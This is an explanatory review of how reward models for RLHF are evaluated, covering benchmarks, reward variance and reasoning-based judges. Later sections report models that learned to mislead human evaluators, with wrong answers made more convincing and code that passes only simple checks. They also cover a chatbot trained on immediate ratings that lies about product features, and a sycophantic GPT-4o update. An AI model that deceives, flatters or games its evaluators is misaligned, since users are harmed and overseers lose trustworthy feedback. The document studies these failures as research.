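Raw upvotes would have been misleading because older stories have had more time to collect votes, so Fein and colleagues kept only pairs in which the winner was posted later. They also required a clear gap in votes and removed pairs until the longer story won about half the time, down from 65%. These steps affected training. A small reward model trained on pairs matched without regard to posting time reached only about 65% accuracy on the test set, despite having far more data. One trained without balancing for length reached about 70% and nearly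 always preferred the longer story.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best of the off-the-shelf judges tested, agreeing with readers on 73% of pairs. Reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, trained on 43,827 similar pairs, reached 78%. Data from a particular group can therefore help more than a larger model in predicting that group's taste. The off-the-shelf judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may match the reward models.

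Asking for reasoning made the judge less accurate, whereas in PPE it helped. A trained judge that wrote an explanation before its verdict was right 72% of the time, against 78% for one that gave only the verdict. It learned from explanations written by GPT-4.1, so poor examples may have caused the drop. But the difference from PPE makes sense, because reasoning can reveal the right answer to a math problem but can't prove that a joke is funny. Arena-Hard has the judge write its own answer first, as Tan and colleagues did in most of their tests. That would also be of little use here, because two excellent stories may have nothing in common.

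Fein and colleagues also checked their reward model on new stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. For each of 40 prompts, the reward model picked the best and worst of 64 stories, and 46 crowdworkers compared the two. The researchers report that the crowdworkers' preferences agreed with the reward model's. But the best and worst of so many stories should be much easier to tell apart than the outputs of two RLHF checkpoints.

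## Do reward-model test scores predict the trained model?

People usually test a reward model to learn how good a policy it will produce. Training a policy with it would show this directly but is slow and expensive, so they score the reward model on stored answers instead. To check whether these scores predict policy quality, researchers have to train a policy with each of several reward models and see whether the policies rank in the same order as the scores. Few have done so, and the results so far depend heavily on the training method.

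### Nine reward models on Chatbot Arena

Frick and colleagues built PPE, with its 16,038 Arena votes and correctness set, to predict RLHF outcomes. They designed the correctness set to resemble training conditions. They took questions from five benchmarks on general knowledge, math, science, Python programming and instruction following. For each question, one of four models wrote 32 answers, and the benchmark's checker marked each one right or wrong.

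Frick and colleagues dropped most questions on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were right, leaving 2,555 questions with 81,760 answers. The lower limit removes many questions that a model got right only by a lucky guess, a problem that affects JudgeBench.

With 32 answers per question, researchers can simulate best-of-n for any n up to 32 and see whether a reward model starts to pick worse answers as n grows. For example, when choosing among Claude 3 Haiku's answers, InternLM2-7B picked a correct one 56.5% of the time at the best n for each benchmark, but 46.2% at n = 32. The rate for Athene-RM-70B, a stronger reward model, fell only from 63.3% to 60.5%.

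For the training experiment, the researchers chose nine general-purpose reward models with high scores on the original RewardBench, a 2024 test made of stored pairs. The policy was always Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, 7,000 of them from Arena and the rest from exam and math questions outside PPE. Each reward model scored all the answers. For each prompt, the answer it scored highest became the preferred answer in a training pair, and an answer from a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. The researchers trained one policy on each set of pairs using DPO with identical settings, so the policies differed only in which reward model had labelled the data.

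In September 2024 the nine policies ran on Arena for six days with three unmodified Meta models. The 12 models competed only against each other, and visitors cast 12,190 votes. The table gives the results for the nine policies and their starting model, along with each reward model's average accuracy on pairs from the correctness set.

| Reward model used in training | Correctness accuracy | Arena score | Arena score with style control |
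|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 1216 | 1209 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 1209 | 1203 |
| InternLM2-7B | 60% | 1204 | 1201 |
| OffsetBias, 8B | 64% | 1200 | 1197 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 61% | 1189 | 1185 |
| None (starting model) | – | 1178 | 1177 |
| Skywork-Reward, 8B | 61% | 1176 | 1171 |
| Skywork-Reward, 27B | 56% | 1173 | 1170 |
| InternLM2-20B | 63% | 1173 | 1170 |
| Nemotron-4 Reward, 340B | 61% | 1172 | 1170 |

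Four of the nine trained policies scored slightly below the model they started from. Each score has a confidence interval of about ±10 points, so these four reward models may have had no effect rather than a harmful one. The best policy gained only 38 points, which means it would win about 55% of votes against the starting model. The size of the reward model did not predict the outcome. The largest, with 340 billion parameters, came last, and the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 did worse than the 7-billion one.

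### Which scores predicted the Arena results

Accuracy on human votes was the best predictor. Frick and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.77 between PPE's scores and the policies' Arena results. Correctness was a weaker predictor, with a correlation of about 0.60 between the accuracies and Arena scores in the table above. Math was the most predictive of the five subjects.

The original RewardBench did worst, with a negative correlation. One reason may be how the researchers picked the nine reward models. If every candidate already scores high on a test, the remaining differences are small and may reflect luck or tuning to the test. Malik and colleagues found some evidence of tuning. Scores on the old and new versions of RewardBench matched less closely for other developers' reward models, which could have been tuned to the old version, than for the team's own.

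PPE also uses each reward model to rank the 20 chatbots in its vote data and compares that ranking with the human one. This measure had almost no correlation with the Arena results, probably because DPO uses the reward model's choices one pair at a time, while a ranking averages them over thousands of pairs. The pairs in the DPO data also come from a single model, so the ability to tell a strong chatbot from a weak one helps little.

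A reward model's score on its weakest kind of prompt predicted the outcome slightly better than its average score did, with a correlation of up to 0.80 compared with 0.77. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any weak area during training. This would make sense for PPO, but in this experiment the reward models labelled the data once, before training began, so the policy could not find new weaknesses as it changed. The difference between the two correlations is also far too small to establish with nine reward models.

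The main problem with all of these comparisons is their small sample size. By the usual formula, a correlation of 0.77 from nine cases is compatible with a true value between about 0.2 and 0.95. A single reward model can also change the result. Without Athene-RM-70B, the correlation between correctness accuracy and Arena score falls from 0.60 to 0.33.

Frick and colleagues also compared many predictors, with 25 combinations of metric and subject for correctness and 49 combinations of metric and prompt category for human votes in their main comparison. With nine reward models, a predictor unrelated to the outcome has a correlation above 0.67 or below -0.67 about one time in 20, so three or four of 74 such predictors would reach that level by chance. The broad pattern, in which accuracy on votes predicted well across categories, is more believable than any single figure.

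Human-vote accuracy also had an advantage because Arena visitors supplied the votes in the test set, most of the training prompts and the final verdicts on the policies. If Frick and colleagues had instead measured whether the policies became better at math, correctness might well have been the better predictor. The results moved in that direction when they used style-controlled Arena scores as the outcome, with the correlations for human-vote accuracy falling slightly and those for correctness staying the same. The reward models may therefore have predicted votes partly by favoring the length and formatting that voters prefer.

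The result comes from one 8-billion-parameter policy and one offline training method, so the reward models never scored anything the policies wrote after training began. This matters for a reward model like InternLM2-7B, which produced the third-best policy even though its picks got much worse as n grew in the best-of-n simulation. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that PPO, which carries more risk of overoptimization, may need different qualities in a reward model.

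### Best-of-n and PPO with the same reward models

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict results from both best-of-n and PPO, measuring those results with standard benchmarks instead of votes. For best-of-n, Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained on demonstrations but not yet on preferences, generated 16 answers to each question from seven benchmarks, including math, coding, factual questions and open-ended instructions. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest, and the researchers graded the selected answers.

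The average score on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the average best-of-n result. The factuality domain was the best single predictor, and the math domain predicted math and coding results especially well. Many of the 113 reward models are versions that the researchers trained with slightly different data and settings, so they provide less evidence than 113 unrelated models would. The evidence is still far stronger than a correlation from nine cases.

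One would expect a close match here because the two tasks are almost the same. In RewardBench 2, the reward model mostly picks the best of four stored answers, and in best-of-n it picks the best of 16. The match may also depend on the policy. Malik and colleagues first tried stronger models, including the finished version of Tulu 3, but so many of these models' answers were correct that the choice of reward model made little difference. They chose the weaker model because its answers varied more. RewardBench 2 is therefore probably less informative than 0.87 suggests when the policy is strong and the questions are easy.

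The researchers used PPO to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models and averaged the results over nine benchmarks. The model scored 54.1 before PPO. A published version of the same model, trained with DPO on some of the same preference data, scored 60.3. The table shows six of the 17 reward models. "Flipped" means that the researchers reversed preference labels in the training data to produce a bad reward model.

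| Base of the reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 55.5 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, flipped | 41.4 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, flipped | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

Nine of the 17 reward models shared the policy's lineage, had seen similar prompts in training and scored reasonably well on RewardBench 2. Their scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, but their PPO results all fell between 59.5 and 60.7. The second-lowest scorer had the best PPO result, and the lowest scorer had a better result than the highest scorer, which reached 59.8. The correlation between test score and PPO result for these nine models is about −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models.

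Adding the three reward models with flipped labels raises the correlation to about 0.88, because all three did badly both on the test and in training. Whether RewardBench 2 appears to predict PPO results therefore depends on how bad the worst reward models in the comparison are. Researchers can use the test with some confidence to avoid a broken reward model, but they learn almost nothing about PPO from the difference between a score of 60 and a score of 68.

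The reported PPO results probably understate the differences between reward models. For each reward model, the researchers tried several settings and reported the best checkpoint. If a poor reward model improves the policy at first and then ruins it, the best checkpoint comes from before the decline, so the table doesn't show the damage. A researcher who can't evaluate every checkpoint would see larger differences. The nine benchmarks also mostly measure skills such as math and coding, where preference training may have limited room to help, so reward models that differ in other ways could still produce policies with the same average score.

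### When the reward model and policy have different origins

The reward model in the first row of the table scored highest of all 17 on RewardBench 2 and gave the best results with best-of-16, but PPO training with it barely improved the policy. Two other reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had similarly weak PPO results, 55.8 and 56.4. Two more had the right base but had learned only from a different preference dataset, whose prompts differed from those in PPO training. Their policies reached 57.0 and 58.5.

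Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for PPO should come from the same lineage as the policy. The difference in lineage here is small, since Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B are both post-trained versions of the same base model. The researchers advise against simply downloading the top reward model on a leaderboard, and suggest applying its data and training recipe to one's own model.

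The same reward models worked very well in best-of-16, so they could pick out good answers from the starting policy. The problem must have arisen as PPO changed the policy or in how PPO used the scores. Malik and colleagues show that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model, even when trained on the same data. A reward model based on Llama might therefore train a Tulu policy to write more like Llama, but nobody has tested whether this explains the poor results.

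The scale of the scores could also explain the gap. If a reward model's scores are close together, the policy gains less by moving away from its starting point, and the KL penalty restrains it more. Malik and colleagues repeated these runs with the KL coefficient β at 0.0325 instead of 0.05, and the gap remained, which rules out a small mismatch in scale but not a large one. They also trained only one policy. Without the reverse experiment, using Tulu-based reward models to train a Llama policy, it is hard to tell whether the gap comes from a mismatch of lineage or from some other weakness of the Llama-based reward models.

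PPE's results suggest that lineage matters less for offline DPO. InternLM2-7B comes from a different model family than the Llama policy it helped train, yet that policy still gained 26 points on Arena. In that experiment, the reward model only had to rank answers written by the starting model, as in best-of-n.

### Equal accuracy, unequal policies

The reward models in the Arena and RewardBench 2 experiments differed in size, data and base model at once. For a more controlled comparison, Wen, Lou and colleagues trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, reversing a different share of the training labels for each (*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, 2024). They then optimised a policy against each one, using best-of-n and PPO.

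Each of the ten took a turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, which gives 90 pairs. For each pair, the researchers calculated the share of the possible improvement that the proxy delivered:

share = (gold score after training on proxy − gold score at start) / (gold score after training on gold − gold score at start)

A policy might start with a gold score of 1.0 and reach 3.0 when trained on the gold model, but 2.2 when trained on the proxy. Training on the proxy would then achieve 1.2 / 2.0, or 60%, of the possible gain, and researchers call the missing 40% regret.

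A proxy's accuracy on RewardBench pairs, labelled by the gold model, correlated with this share at 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO. Malik and colleagues later found a much larger difference between the two methods, in the same direction. Proxies with nearly the same accuracy often had quite different shares. Wen and colleagues' 90 pairs of proxy and gold models came from only ten reward models and ten policies for each method, so their correlations are less certain than they would be with 90 independent cases.

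They also worked out what one would expect if a proxy's errors were only independent noise, with the noise and the gold scores both normally distributed. Accuracy then fixes how much of each extra point of proxy score is real. Wen and colleagues solved the relation numerically, but it also has a simple form. If a is the accuracy, then

gold points gained per proxy point = sin²(π × (a − 0.5))

At 75% accuracy, half of every gain is real, and at 85% accuracy about 79% is. In the experiments, reward models with similar accuracy were not always equally good to optimise against, although these figures imply that equal accuracy would make them equally good for best-of-n. With one gold model, the gold score hardly fell however hard the researchers optimised. With another, it fell for nearly every proxy, including some about as accurate as proxies in the first group. Accuracy gives systematic errors,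 such as those caused by a bias towards long answers, the same weight as random errors, although systematic errors do more damage.

Wen and colleagues tried several ways to make accuracy more predictive and found that the quality of the answers in a test pair mattered. For PPO, accuracy predicted best when the test paired one of the best answers with a middling one, while for best-of-n it was better to pair a middling answer with a poor one. PPO moves a policy further than best-of-n does, so its answers soon resemble the best ones in the test. The reward model then has to tell good answers from very good ones, which a test set full of obviously bad answers doesn't check.

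Matching the test prompts to the intended use also helped for best-of-n. Reward-model accuracy on math prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with the best-of-n result on math, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on the other categories. With PPO this advantage disappeared, and the correlation for math was only 0.15. The researchers suggest that different kinds of prompt influence each other during PPO training. Using five answers per prompt instead of two improved the correlations only slightly, for example from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO.

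### How far apart the scores are

Accuracy depends only on how a reward model ranks answers, but PPO also uses the differences between their scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that these differences can matter more than the ranking, at least early in training. Their key quantity is reward variance, which measures how widely the scores vary across the answers the current policy is likely to give to a prompt.

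Suppose a policy answers a question correctly half the time and incorrectly the other half, and almost never writes gibberish. Three reward models score these answers on a scale from −1 to 1.

| | Policy writes it | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Incorrect answer | 50% | 0.0 | 0.9 | −1.0 |
| Gibberish | Almost never | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
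| Accuracy on the three pairs | | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Reward variance | | 0.25 | 0.0025 | 1.0 |

Models A and B both rank the answers perfectly and use the whole scale. But B scores the two answers the policy actually writes only 0.1 points apart, and uses the rest of its range on gibberish. When two answers are equally likely, the variance of their scores is the square of the gap divided by four, so B's variance is a hundredth of A's.

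To see the effect on learning, take a very simple policy that stores one adjustable number for each answer, and leave out the KL penalty. If p is the probability of the correct answer, each small step of policy-gradient training raises its log odds by

learning rate × 2 × p × (1 − p) × gap between the two scores

With a learning rate of 1, the first step with A adds 0.5 to the log odds, which makes the policy correct 62% of the time. The first step with B adds 0.05, which makes it correct 51% of the time. With small steps, B takes ten times as long as A to reach any given accuracy.

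A KL penalty makes the difference permanent. Under the standard objective, the best policy multiplies the odds of the correct answer by exp(gap / β). With β at 0.1, this factor is about 22,000 for A and 2.7 for B, so a policy trained with B would be correct at most about 73% of the time.

Model C wrongly scores gibberish above an incorrect answer. But the policy almost never writes gibberish, and C separates the correct and incorrect answers by two points, so it trains the policy twice as fast as A despite its lower accuracy. An accuracy test that included gibberish would rank C last and couldn't distinguish A from B.

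Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this for language models. The time needed to raise the reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as one over the cube root of the reward variance, so a hundredfold drop in variance makes the minimum time about 4.6 times as long. For simple policies like the one in the example, they also prove that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model but fast with a very inaccurate one. Since variance depends on the policy's outputs, the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another. This may explain Malik and colleagues' results with different lineages, although they didn't report the variance.

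The distances between scores don't affect best-of-n, which uses only their order. Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-n. The distances also didn't matter for the DPO procedure in the Arena experiment, where each reward model only had to rank 16 answers. They do matter for PPO and related algorithms. Some of these, such as GRPO, divide each prompt's rewards by their spread, which would remove the difference between A and B in a case this simple. Razin and colleagues still report that their theory's implications hold for GRPO.

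### Testing reward variance in training

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with several reward models, using ArmoRM as the gold model. They trained five of the reward models on data in which the share of pairs written by the policy ranged from all to none. They made a sixth by compressing the gold model's scores without changing their order. They rescaled all the reward models so that their variances were comparable.

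| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on stored answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold model, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed gold model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first two passes through the data, some of the proxies improved the policy more than even the real gold model did. With longer training, the gold score levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell. Accuracy therefore still matters in long training runs, which is consistent with Gao and colleagues' work on overoptimization.

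After one pass through the data, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in gold score. The average of variance and accuracy had a higher correlation, 0.94. Accuracy alone had a negative correlation, but this means little because the rank correlations appear to come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. They also say that accuracy isn't always negatively correlated with the gain. The experiment confirms that the effect exists, but it doesn't show how often ordinary reward models have too little variance.

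The first and third rows of the table are more relevant to choosing a test set. The reward model trained on none of the policy's own answers scores 13 points higher on stored answers than the one trained only on them, but seven points lower on the policy's answers. Across the experiments, reward models that scored well on stored answers but poorly on the policy's answers produced poor policies and tended to cause overoptimization. Researchers using a standard benchmark, which tests on stored answers, would therefore have chosen the wrong reward model.

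Wen and colleagues, by contrast, found that testing on the policy's own answers didn't consistently improve prediction. The two findings are compatible because the studies varied their reward models in different ways. Wen and colleagues varied only the share of wrong labels, which probably makes a reward model worse on answers from any source. Razin and colleagues varied the source of the answers the reward models had learned from. Public reward models also differ in this way, so researchers who choose among them have good reason to test on answers from their own policy.

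Razin and colleagues also used four public reward models to train policies from two families. The best reward model differed between policies. The one with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest variance for every policy. It produced the largest gains in its own reward, but not in the gold score, because it was too inaccurate. The policies were not evaluated by people.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

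Many newer reward models are language models that write out their reasoning before choosing an answer. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, which have almost the same accuracy on three test sets. Each was used to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B, with reinforcement learning. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's performance collapsed when it was trained with RRM-32B, while with Qwen3-14B it kept improving on general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks.

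Lai and colleagues then looked at the reasons the two models had given. In their example, someone says that a presentation went terribly, and a reward model correctly prefers the kinder of two replies, but only because it has bullet points. They call a correct verdict with a wrong reason spurious correctness, and measure it as the share of correct verdicts whose reasons don't match a reference explanation. A policy trained on such verdicts could learn to write bullet points rather than kinder replies.

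| Test set | RRM-32B accuracy | Qwen3-14B accuracy | RRM-32B spurious | Qwen3-14B spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| RewardBench 2, as pairs | 88.5% | 87.9% | 36.7% | 20.1% |
| PPE's human votes | 65.1% | 65.2% | 62.4% | 36.9% |

The two reward models have nearly the same accuracy but differ more clearly in their share of spurious verdicts. Lai and colleagues conclude that sound reasons predict the outcome of RLHF better than correct verdicts do. However, the comparison involves only two reward models, and they differ in other ways. Qwen3-14B belongs to the same family as the policy, which could itself be an advantage if Malik and colleagues are right that lineage matters.

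The researchers also trained new reward models under a stricter rule, which gave credit only when the verdict was correct and the reasons matched the reference. With Qwen3-14B as the starting model, this rule reduced spurious verdicts on HelpSteer3 from 40.0% to 29.2%. Rewarding correct verdicts alone raised spurious verdicts to 46.9%, even though accuracy rose slightly, from 74.1% to 75.5%. Training only for accuracy can therefore worsen a reward model's reasoning while improving its score. Lai and colleagues report that policies trained with the stricter-rule reward models improved consistently across subjects.

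This comparison is more convincing than the one between two unrelated models, because both versions started from the same model. But the stricter rule also had the reward model learn from a stronger model's analysis as well as from the labels, because Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations. Some of the benefit may come from that analysis, whether or not unsound reasons were the original problem.

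The reference explanations also may not match the voters' real reasons, because Arena visitors don't record why they voted. For PPE's votes, Gemini was told which answer had won and supplied a plausible reason, even where the visitor had voted carelessly or just liked the layout. If the visitor liked the layout, a reward model that mentions it may be describing the vote accurately and still have its explanation marked as spurious. A model's written reasons may also differ from whatever produced its verdict.

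Gemini 3 Pro agreed with only 62.7% of the Arena votes, fewer than the much smaller Qwen3-14B did, but had by far the lowest share of spurious verdicts, at 1.6%. However, it was grading its own reasons against explanations it had also written.

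## When test gains do not carry over to use

A policy trained with a good reward model may score better on tests without leaving its users any better off. Real-world performance is what happens to the user and the task after the policy answers. If a shopper asks a chatbot for a television with 8K resolution, the chatbot's real-world performance depends on whether the one she buys has 8K and is worth the price. A thumbs-up at the end of the chat measures only immediate approval, because she hasn't seen the television yet. A quiz on television specifications measures correctness on selected questions, and a chatbot could pass it but still not tell her that no set in the shop has 8K.

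Following users that far is slow and expensive, so most of the evidence comes from experiments that measure a substitute for the consequences, and from one product release that went wrong.

### Approval and correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes answers better or only more convincing, using two tasks with known answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long story or article and argued for its choice. In the other, a coding model of the same size wrote Python programs.

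The researchers trained the question-answering model with PPO against two reward models, one based on Chatbot Arena votes and one on people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, the reward was passing the two easiest of each problem's tests. This imitated people in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the problem's tests, an average of 34.

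For each task, people then judged outputs for 250 questions from the model before and after training, without knowing which version had written them. They earned more money for correct judgments. For question answering, 35 evaluators had three minutes per question and could see the passage. For programming, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
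|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. On the questions, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

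Only a test with known answers could reveal this, because approval mixes two things:

approval = share correct × approval of right answers + share wrong × approval of wrong answers

Suppose half of a policy's answers are right, and people approve 70% of the right answers and 45% of the wrong ones. Overall approval is 57.5%. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that people approve 65% of them, approval rises to 67.5%. But approval would also reach 67.5% if the policy's accuracy rose from 50% to 90% and people judged as well as before, so a researcher who sees only the approval rate can't tell which of these happened.

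The problem persisted even though the evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%. The trained model's program was harder to read but passed every test the evaluators wrote, while the error in the untrained model's program was easy to find.

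In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found serious faults in the training that the original paper doesn't mention. The code cut each passage so short that, according to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained the information needed to answer. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could not assess whether answers were correct. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the trained policies chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

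Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the Arena reward model, using the newer Llama 3.1, full passages and a prompt that asked for reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment. When they put the missing-text faults back but kept their other changes, accuracy remained close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They conclude that the reward hacking had disappeared. But a rising reward with flat accuracy is close to what the original paper reported, and they didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether people would have found these answers more convincing.

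*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that cutting inputs is common in reinforcement-learning software, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. Their evaluators did lack the time, since a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read. However, a developer who wanted correct answers would not deliberately train on questions with the evidence removed. The programming result is less affected: the code cut about a third of the problem descriptions, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect there.

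The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF misleads people. It is better evidence that researchers who measure only approval can mistake a failure for a success, because a badly flawed training run produced policies that people approved of more often.

### Feedback after the consequences

Many requests have no answer key, but people can still judge advice by its results. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared feedback given right after a conversation with feedback given once the rater knew the outcome. In the main setting, a chatbot advises a shopper who needs a particular feature. The chatbot can see the features and prices of three products, but the shopper has to ask about them.

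The researchers define the shopper's true utility as 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if she buys a product without the feature. If the product has the feature, her utility is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid. Paying $1,000 when a suitable product was available for $800 gives a utility of 0.8.

Immediate feedback rewards a chatbot for raising expectations, whether or not the product meets them. Suppose none of the televisions has 8K, but the chatbot says that one does and the shopper is 90% sure this is true. If the price is right, she expects a utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 from buying it. If the chatbot tells the truth, she buys nothing and expects 0, so the lie gets the better rating if she rates the conversation immediately. After she finds out that the television lacks 8K, the lie is worth −1 and the truth is still worth 0.

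When Liang and colleagues trained chatbots on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose while true utility fell below zero. Both rose when the feedback came after the outcome. However, Llama 3.1 70B simulated the shopper, the ratings and the outcomes, and a simulated rater can differ from a real one in ways that affect training.

The researchers also ran a study with 200 people. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained on feedback given after the outcome. Participants asked about the products, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product had the required feature. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

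| Chatbot trained on | Immediate rating | Later rating | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Feedback after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The chatbots' immediate ratings differ by only 0.05, with a standard error of about 0.14, while their later ratings differ by more than one point. A researcher who collected only the immediate ratings would have found no difference between the chatbots.

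Parts of the human study were still artificial. Both chatbots had learned from a model's ratings, and participants saw replies generated in advance. The researchers told participants which feature they needed, and nobody ended up with an unsuitable television. The only consequence was learning one checkable fact within minutes. Someone who takes career advice might not know for years whether it was good, and by then many other things will have affected the outcome. The study shows that asking participants later can change which of two policies looks better, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

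### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

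The update had gone through several checks before release.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Stored tests of skills such as math and coding, and of chat and personality | Generally good, including on behaviour |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt the behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style |
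| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI had to decide whether a few testers' impressions were enough reason to hold back an update that had good results. It released the update, mainly because the user trial was positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had combined to cause the problem. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Testing each change separately would not have been enough to catch the problem.

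The user trial also counted thumbs-up ratings, which were part of the training reward. A policy trained to earn thumbs-up should do well on a test that counts them, even if its users are worse off. Real users judged the answers to their own requests, but the trial measured only what they liked at the time, and they liked the sycophantic version. OpenAI published no figures, so outsiders can't tell how strong the positive results were.

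In its first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That resembles the later ratings in the shopping study, although some people may stay satisfied with flattery for a long time. OpenAI then announced further changes:

- It would add sycophancy tests to the release process.
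- Problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could block a release, even if user trials looked good.
- Hands-on testing would count for more, and some updates would first go to volunteers.

Researchers can test for basic sycophancy without votes by asking each factual question twice, once with the user's mistaken opinion attached, and counting how often the policy changes a correct answer to agree with the user. This turns part of the problem into an objective-preference test, but it wouldn't detect a model that encourages someone's anger, because no fact determines the right response in that case.

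### When experts disagree

Relying more on experts helps only if they agree about what a good answer is. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 responses from four language models to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute session on using the scales, the psychiatrists independently scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy, correctness and potential harm.

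The researchers measured agreement between raters with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in the ratings that comes from differences between the responses rather than from the raters. It ranged from 0.087 for boundaries (how clearly a response states the limits of what an AI can do) to 0.295 for active listening. A common guideline treats anything below 0.40 as poor.

Averaging several raters gives a more stable label. If r is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of an average of k raters is

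k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With three psychiatrists, this gives about 0.22 for boundaries and 0.56 for active listening. Reaching 0.75, which is excellent under the same guideline, would take 32 psychiatrists for boundaries and eight for active listening.

Even a stable average may not represent anyone's opinion. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 for boundaries because they wanted the model to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The second psychiatrist gave 170 responses a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2. The two scores for those 163 responses average 3, which neither psychiatrist gave them.

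A single label for boundaries therefore depends more on the psychiatrist than on the response. If the stricter psychiatrist labelled the training data, a reward model could learn to favour explicit disclaimers, and a policy trained with it might gain nothing for its disclaimers if the other psychiatrist labelled the test set. This disagreement comes from different views of what an AI should do, so more careful labelling won't remove it as it could the careless errors in crowdworkers' votes.

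The psychiatrists also tended to disagree more when the stakes were higher. Their scores differed from their shared average by about 0.60 points for responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for responses to people with ADHD. According to the abstract, suicide and self-harm produced the most disagreement, but the detailed results show slightly more for hallucinations.

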